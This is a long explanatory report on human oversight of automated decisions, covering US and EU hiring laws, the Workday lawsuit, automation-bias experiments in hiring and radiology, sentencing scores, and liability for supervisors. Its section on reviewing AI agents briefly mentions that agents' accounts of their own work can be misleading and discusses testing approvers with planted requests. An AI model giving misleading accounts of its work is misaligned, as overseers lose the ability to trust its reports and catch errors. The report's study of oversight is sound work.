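| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The employer considers nothing else | Everyone who scores below 70 gets a rejection |
| The output counts for more than any other criterion | The score counts for 50%, an interview for 30% and a writing test for 20% |
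| The output overrules other conclusions, including a person's | A recruiter wants to interview somebody, but a low score prevents it |

If the employer in the second example changed the weights to 40% for the score, 40% for the interview and 20% for the test, the tool could fall outside the law. This could happen even without a formula. If a recruiter glances at each CV and then follows the score almost every time, the employer can still say that the CV counts for at least as much as the score, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Unlike the EU guidelines on Article 22, New York's rules include no test of whether the person has any real influence.

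### What the audit measures

The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For a tool that selects people, the key figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 120 of 400 men (30%) and 60 of 300 women (20%), the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool. However, a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit.

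For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a large difference near the top. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 480 ÷ 520, or 0.92, which is close to equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43.

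The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

### Few audits and fewer complaints

A team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University checked the websites of 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice about their tools. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools because recruiters had enough discretion. Outsiders can't tell why an employer posted nothing, which is a serious defect in a law meant to create transparency.

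*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the city's consumer and worker protection department relied largely on complaints, and a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the department had received only two in two years. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know the employer used. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

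### Discrimination rules in California and Illinois

Federal law prohibits hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without a good business reason, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give these "disparate impact" cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but they now depend more on private lawyers and state law.

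California's Civil Rights Council applied the state's discrimination law to automated systems in rules that took effect on 1 October 2025. The rules cover software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so involving a recruiter doesn't exempt an employer. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but they give employers a practical reason to test before they are sued, because a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how well, and what it did about the results.

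Illinois took a similar approach in HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. An employer may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use postcodes as a proxy for one. It must also tell applicants and employees when it uses AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion, but the law does not require a person to review the output.

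An older Illinois law on video interviews does have a separate rule for decisions based on AI alone. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of the videos to decide whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of those it selects and rejects. This duty does not apply if staff also assess the videos, so the law, like New York's, gives employers an incentive to add a reviewer in name only.

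### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California's privacy agency has written separate rules on automated decisions for businesses above certain size or data thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. They apply when software replaces human decision-making. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that for human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

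That test is much stricter than New York's. The recruiter who reads 100 of 5,000 applications hasn't analysed anything about the other 4,900, so the employer would struggle to argue that a person was involved in rejecting them.

If the rules apply, the employer must tell applicants before using the software and, on request, explain how it processed their information. The employer must also let them opt out of the automated decision, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a further exception for hiring lets the employer offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

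Most employers will presumably say that their screening software fits this exception. The exception is reasonable for a well-validated typing test. It is harder to defend for a program that infers ability from the wording of a CV, because the applicant loses the chance to ask a person whether the inference is correct.

### Colorado replaces its AI act before it starts

Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, in May 2024. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before its main duties took effect. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and that it drops the earlier act's requirements for reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

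Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" a decision about employment, credit or certain other services. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must describe the software's role and explain the applicant's rights, which include asking for "meaningful human review" as far as it is commercially reasonable. The law describes the reviewer's task more precisely than most laws do. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not "default to the system output".

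The word "reasonable" could still remove much of the benefit. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would make the employer prove that a review wasn't commercially reasonable, based on factors such as the harm to the applicant, the cost and the availability of reviewers. In one example, software picks ten people for interviews from 87 applicants. Reviewing all 77 rejections at six minutes each would take less than eight hours. Reviewing 4,900 would take 490 hours, which an employer could more plausibly refuse to do.

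The August draft also allowed some reviews that didn't examine the underlying evidence. In an example about a store credit card, the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked as intended and applied the right cut-off. If an employer could treat job applications the same way, a reviewer might uphold a rejection without reading the CV, which would be hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence.

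The law firm ZwillGen points out that human review doesn't automatically take a tool outside the law. The interim draft rules of 6 October go further, presuming that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The objection has some force, since a careful recruiter will often agree with a good tool. But the employer has the records and can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

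Colorado may not enforce the law immediately. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April. The October draft still kept 1 January 2027 as its effective date. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must generally give a business 60 days to fix a curable violation.

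### Hiring under the EU AI Act

The employment entry in Annex III of the AI Act covers software for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers software for deciding promotions and dismissals, monitoring performance, and allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers would be covered, but one that assigns shifts only by availability probably would not.

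Employers must inform workers and their representatives about such software, but neither can veto it unless national law allows them to. In Germany, for example, an employer with a works council needs the council's approval for its guidelines on selecting staff, even if it uses AI to write them. Applicants from outside the company aren't yet its workers, so they depend on the Act's separate duty to inform the people a decision is about.

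Neither duty applies yet, but since February 2025 employers have been banned from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a person reviews the AI's output, and the European Commission's guidelines extend it to job interviews.

### A human decision for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people who find work through apps, whether or not they are employees. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. A platform that wants to block a suspicious account at 3 a.m. therefore needs somebody on duty to decide. The rule would have applied to the drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated over suspected fraud.

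The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms also need enough trained staff with the authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline these staff for using it. This protection should ease the EDPS's concern about reviewers who are afraid to override a system.

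The directive's requirement for a human decision mainly helps people who already have an account with a platform, but some of its other rules cover applicants from the start of recruitment. Platforms may not process data about an applicant's emotional state or private conversations, and they must disclose the automated systems they use for selection. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. As with the credit directive, workers in a country that is late generally can't enforce these rights against a private platform.

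### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit is against Workday, which supplies hiring software and says it does not reject applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithms discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). According to his complaint, he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no recruiter had read the application.

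Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. Mobley argues that Workday is an agent because its customers delegate to it the job of screening out applicants, which employers traditionally do themselves. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on this theory. She distinguished software that participates in a decision, by recommending some people and rejecting others, from a tool that only carries out the employer's own criteria. She didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

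In May 2025 she provisionally certified a "collective" for the age claim, which lets other applicants aged 40 or over join the case. More than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in California, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. That was the latest substantive ruling reported by early December.

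On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age collective and to refuse certification of nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, that customers choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

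This comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. To learn whether the software made a difference, someone would have to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at each group of employers. Workday has a stronger argument that people its software never scored can't blame the software. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

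### Who answers for a rejection

Employers remain liable for discrimination whether or not the software's maker is also liable, and the individual recruiter is rarely the defendant. From January, Colorado's law will state explicitly that using automated software is no defence, and Mills reports that Connecticut has had a similar rule since 1 October 2026.

If Mobley's theory succeeds, suppliers will share that liability. California's civil rights rules already treat anyone who screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, even if the screening is done through automated systems. In discrimination cases under Colorado law, courts will divide fault between the developer and the employer according to what each did wrong. The developer will be liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. A supplier generally won't be able to shift its share to the employer by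 contract.

Dividing responsibility between employer and supplier makes sense because each has information the other lacks. The employer knows what the job requires and which settings it chose. But an employer that rejects 40 people can't detect a small bias against applicants over 50, while a supplier that processes millions of applications could, if somebody records the applicants' ages. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert in its case didn't analyse age because the data in the case didn't include it. Employers have a good reason to hide ages from recruiters, but they could still collect them separately and give them only to an auditor.

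## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, but they also accept errors they would probably have avoided working alone and overturn some correct outputs. Many of the rules on hiring, credit, medicine and sentencing assume that a reviewer improves the result. Researchers test this assumption by giving people wrong or biased advice and seeing whether they follow it.

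### Choosing job candidates with biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth clearly lacked the qualifications, so a careful participant had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

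The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models and added an extreme version that recommended only one group. These are the results for the better-paid occupations:

| Recommendations | Estimated chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
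| White candidates only | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Non-white candidates only | 9% |

People who chose evenly without the AI therefore copied most of the AI's bias, whatever its direction. Some who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still shifted towards them.

Few participants had much experience of hiring, and they earned the same fee whomever they chose. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not make their choices worse. Each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, which is hardly enough to notice a pattern, though a real recruiter may also see too few.

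Professionals with money at stake were much less likely to follow the machine's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

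About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, although following either would have earned most of them more money. The advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals working alone favoured women, those using the fair model favoured neither sex, and those using the generic model favoured men. The fair model didn't remove the bias in favour of Germans.

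So the professionals rejected strong advice almost half the time, but this did not filter out the discrimination. Their own preferences also influenced their choices, with or without AI. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment's main weakness is that it used sums and a repayment game in place of a real job or mortgage, so the 55% may not carry over to a real office.

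### Doctors and wrong suggestions

In medicine, researchers can often check a reviewer's answer against a known diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

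| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced group thus rated only two or three of the 12 misleading cases correctly, and the most experienced group five or six. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

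In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The lower error rate of clinical systems may not be reassuring, because radiologists might be less suspicious of a system that is nearly always right. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

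Newer studies suggest that experience can protect people from the AI's mistakes more than Dratsch's results imply. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases. When the AI's cancer risk estimate was wrong, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among early-stage residents, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among advanced ones. The cases were written descriptions rather than images, which may have made the advice easier to check because the text already stated what a radiologist would normally have to find.

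*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on real brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% when they worked without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without it. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

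Reviewers can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A rule that only requires someone to confirm the AI's alarms would not catch these cancers.

### Judges who disagreed on purpose

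Field evidence from Virginia shows that a person may also reject a machine's recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began using a risk score when sentencing nonviolent offenders. A low score led to a recommendation to divert the offender from jail or prison, but the judge could ignore it.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who had almost the same score but different recommendations. Those just inside the low-risk group were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion.

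Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants. The tool rated these defendants as high risk because age predicts reoffending well, whereas judges have long considered young people less blameworthy. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by four.

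If a judge is lenient towards a 19-year-old with a high risk score, that doesn't necessarily mean either the score or the judge is wrong. The score estimates only the risk of reoffending, while a sentence also has to reflect blame. Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. In the courts where the scores had most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

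Simulations in the version Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024 suggest that strict adherence to Virginia's tool would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. The tool is old, and future offending is hard to predict. Even a model the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. A more accurate tool would give judges better information, but they would still have to decide how much leniency to give defendants for being young.

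### Do people and machines do better together?

Human reviewers sometimes catch the machine's mistakes, particularly when it points to something they can quickly check. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

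*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions.

In an experiment with GPT-4, fifty doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to how well current models would do. The gap between the model and the doctors using it matters more, because a better model won't help much if its users can't tell when to accept its advice.

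### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on an untested assumption. He surveyed 41 policies and objected that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed tools seem acceptable.

Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly flags many honest claimants as fraudulent. Critics object, so the agency promises that an official will review every flag. If the official can't tell false flags from true ones, the review doesn't protect claimants, but it lets the agency deploy the software and blame the official for the mistakes. *Humanwashing* quotes Green as writing that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

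He proposes that, before deploying an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

Green's first objection is too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well, since the advanced residents and the Swedish radiologists did. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers accept that oversight can work, citing British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight, which is close to Green's remedy.

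His second objection is stronger because it holds even if some reviewers are good. An agency that never has to test its reviewers has little reason to find out how good they are. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a reviewer doesn't free a provider from the AI Act's high-risk rules, which partly closes the loophole. New York's hiring law leaves it open.

### What might help reviewers

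Some measures have evidence behind them, though mostly from small experiments.

Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether the course helped. Practice with a failing machine may help more than lectures. In a 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that participants who had seen the automation fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough.

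**Deciding first.** Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made users think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced over-reliance, but users liked these designs least. The AI can still influence people who decide first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents rated mammograms before they saw the AI's output. Some then changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. But the first answer leaves a record, so an auditor can at least see what reviewers changed after seeing the AI's output.

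*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, set by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error. If they miss the same errors as the first model, the light could turn green on a mistake and make the doctor more confident.

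Explanations of a machine's recommendations help reviewers less reliably than lawmakers tend to assume. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

**Workload limits** are supported mostly by common sense, since attention declines with fatigue and heavy caseloads, but none of these experiments compared different caps. The Swedish trial suggests that distributing the work unevenly may be better. Its software assigned most mammograms a single reading by a radiologist and added a second reading only for those it rated riskiest.

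### Why an override rate proves little

Regulators could ask how often reviewers overturn the machine, and Sánchez proposes studying this rate as a safety indicator. A rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases is suspicious, but regulators can learn little else from the rate unless they also know which overrides were right.

Suppose software clears the scans of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. A reviewer can overturn any clearance and refer the patient to a specialist.

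| Reviewer | Clearances overturned | Sick patients caught | Healthy patients referred | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Anna | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Ben | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Carla | 10 | 9 | 1 | 42 |

Anna and Ben both have an override rate of 5%. Anna removes more than half of the wrong outcomes, while Ben nearly doubles them and does little better than someone picking 50 patients at random. Carla overturns far fewer clearances than Ben but does much more good. If all mistakes matter equally, a reviewer improves the result only when more than half of their overrides are right.

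One kind of mistake is often worse than another. If missing a sick patient is ten times as bad as referring a healthy one, the software alone causes 500 units of harm. With Ben, the total is 495, because the 45 sick patients he misses count for 450 and his 45 needless referrals count for 45. Even Ben's review then reduces the harm slightly, though this comparison leaves out his salary.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish between a person taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than the person or the system could alone. The last is the most demanding because the reviewer must also leave correct outputs unchanged. To measure it, an organisation would have to compare the results of the person alone, the system alone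 and the two together on the same kinds of case.

In practice, it is hard to find out which outputs were wrong. A hospital may learn this from later diagnoses, but a bank never discovers whether a refused applicant would have repaid. One solution is to mix cases with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary work, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The test has to include correct outputs as well as errors, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. It also needs a safeguard to keep planted refusals from being sent to real applicants.

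Small tests can mislead. A reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors scores 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If they catch 40 of 50, the range narrows to about 67% to 89%. An employer could pool results across a team to judge whether the oversight works, even if there are too few results to measure each person precisely.

### Reviewing an AI agent

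An AI agent's work is harder to review than a risk score. A score is a single output, but an agent may search files, write code, call other programs and change its plan before it delivers a result. If an agent takes 200 steps and each has an independent 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37%. The reviewer may have to find one wrong step among 200, and a polished final report may not reveal it.

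People cope by taking shortcuts. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Agents' accounts of their own work can also be misleading. Forming a judgment before seeing the machine's answer helps with a mammogram, but it is much less practical when the reviewer would need a day to do the task alone.

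The reviewer's skill may decline too. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. Sánchez reports early evidence from four Polish endoscopy centres. In the three months after they introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% in the three months before. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop.

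As machines improve, a reviewer's own mistakes also matter more compared with the ones the reviewer catches. Suppose improved software missed five sick patients instead of 50. If Anna still caught 80% of them and still referred ten healthy people, she would leave 11 wrong outcomes where the software alone would leave five. Keeping her would make sense only if a missed disease were more than two and a half times as bad as a needless referral. If an agent can delete a database or send a large payment, preventing one disaster could easily justify many unnecessary interruptions, but catching a mistake in a routine document edit probably couldn't.

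That is a reason to require fewer, better-chosen approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, all of which still need testing with agents. A company could start by requiring approval only for actions it can't undo. It could then plant a harmful request among the approval requests in a safe copy of its systems and see whether anyone refuses it.

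## Who is liable when the human could not have prevented the harm?

A supervisor generally isn't liable in law for harm that no careful person could have prevented, so the victim has to look to someone else for compensation. That could be the employer, for giving the supervisor an impossible job, or the manufacturer, for a defective design. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules make it easier to claim against the manufacturer when a product injures someone, but they do little for people who lose money or a job. Even a supervisor who isn't liable may be blamed by the public long before a court hears the case.

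### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a machine fails, the nearest operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed how much was left, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make the accident worse, but they hadn't designed the control room or decided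 to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but the law can follow the same pattern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, so Uber had left a bored safety driver as the last safeguard. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver, who police said had probably been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

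Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it hadn't delivered the dose. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents.

Certification can make the problem worse. Elish notes that an autopilot is working correctly under the certification standards as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the records show only the pilot's failure.

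### What is the person there for?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers who require a human rarely specify what that human should achieve. They identify nine roles the human could play.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the individual case | A radiologist checking a scan |
| Resilience | Take over or shut down in a failure | A pilot after the autopilot disengages |
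| Justificatory | Give reasons | A judge explaining a sentence |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | A bank employee hearing a refused applicant |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | An airline captain |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | An official who signs every fraud flag |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader who must restart a program after a cut-off |
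| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | A driver kept on in an automated lorry |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A clerk entering a customer's details |

One person can have several roles, but the roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand the system but doesn't need the power to override it. A "liability sponge", whose role is to take the blame, only has to be present.

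Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be fair to hold a person responsible for a decision if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. They want lawmakers to state the human's intended role, or to make companies state it. Few companies would admit to hiring someone to absorb liability, but a company that said its supervisor was there to prevent collisions could expect to be asked whether the supervisor had time to do so.

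### Two seconds to stop a machine that needs ten

Suppose an automated vehicle carries containers around a port at 18 kilometres per hour. Fully loaded, it needs ten seconds and 25 metres to stop. Nadia watches 12 of these carriers from a control room. One is about to hit Tom, a self-employed lorry driver, and its software alerts her two seconds before impact, when the carrier is ten metres away.

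| When Nadia presses the stop button | Speed at which the carrier hits Tom |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 14 km/h |
| After one second | 16 km/h |
| Never | 18 km/h |

Nadia can't prevent the collision. An alert at 30 metres would have given her a second to react and the carrier enough room to stop.

If Tom sues Nadia for negligence, he has to show that she failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injuries. She took reasonable care if she pressed the button after one second. If she was watching a film and never pressed it, she was careless, but the carrier would have hit him anyway, so she would be responsible at most for whatever extra injury the last two kilometres per hour caused.

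Tom would probably rather sue the port, which has more money. In American and English law, an employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But a machine can't commit a wrong, so to hold the port liable this way, Tom would have to prove that Nadia or another employee did. His lawyer therefore has a reason to accuse her even if nobody expects her to pay.

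Otherwise Tom has to prove that the port itself was negligent. He might show that it knew from trials that the alerts came too late, or that it let drivers walk where the carriers operated. The port holds most of the evidence. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a 2024 law article, argues that contracts limiting liability also distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm, and proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

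### The EU's new product liability rules

Strict product liability lets Tom claim against the carrier's manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. He has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused him damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates rules from 1985 and expressly includes software. Its recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

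A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A carrier that gives its supervisor two seconds' warning of a collision would probably count as defective. The directive also helps Tom with several practical difficulties.

| Tom's difficulty | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has the logs and test results | If his claim is plausible, the court must order disclosure of relevant evidence, within limits; if the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes a defect |
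| The software is too complex for him to prove what went wrong | If proof is excessively difficult and he shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it |
| The manufacturer blames Nadia | Another person's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to him |
| The manufacturer blames a later software update | This is no defence if the update was within its control |
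| The manufacturer's contract with the port limits its liability | The limit doesn't apply to Tom |

The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

The rule about other people's omissions largely removes the moral crumple zone from Tom's claim. Even if Nadia had been asleep, the manufacturer would owe him full compensation for damage caused by the defect. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the port afterwards.

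The supervisor has less protection if she is injured herself. The directive lets a court reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. If Nadia had been riding in the carrier, the manufacturer could argue that she should have reacted faster. A manufacturer could make the same argument against the injured driver of a partly automated car.

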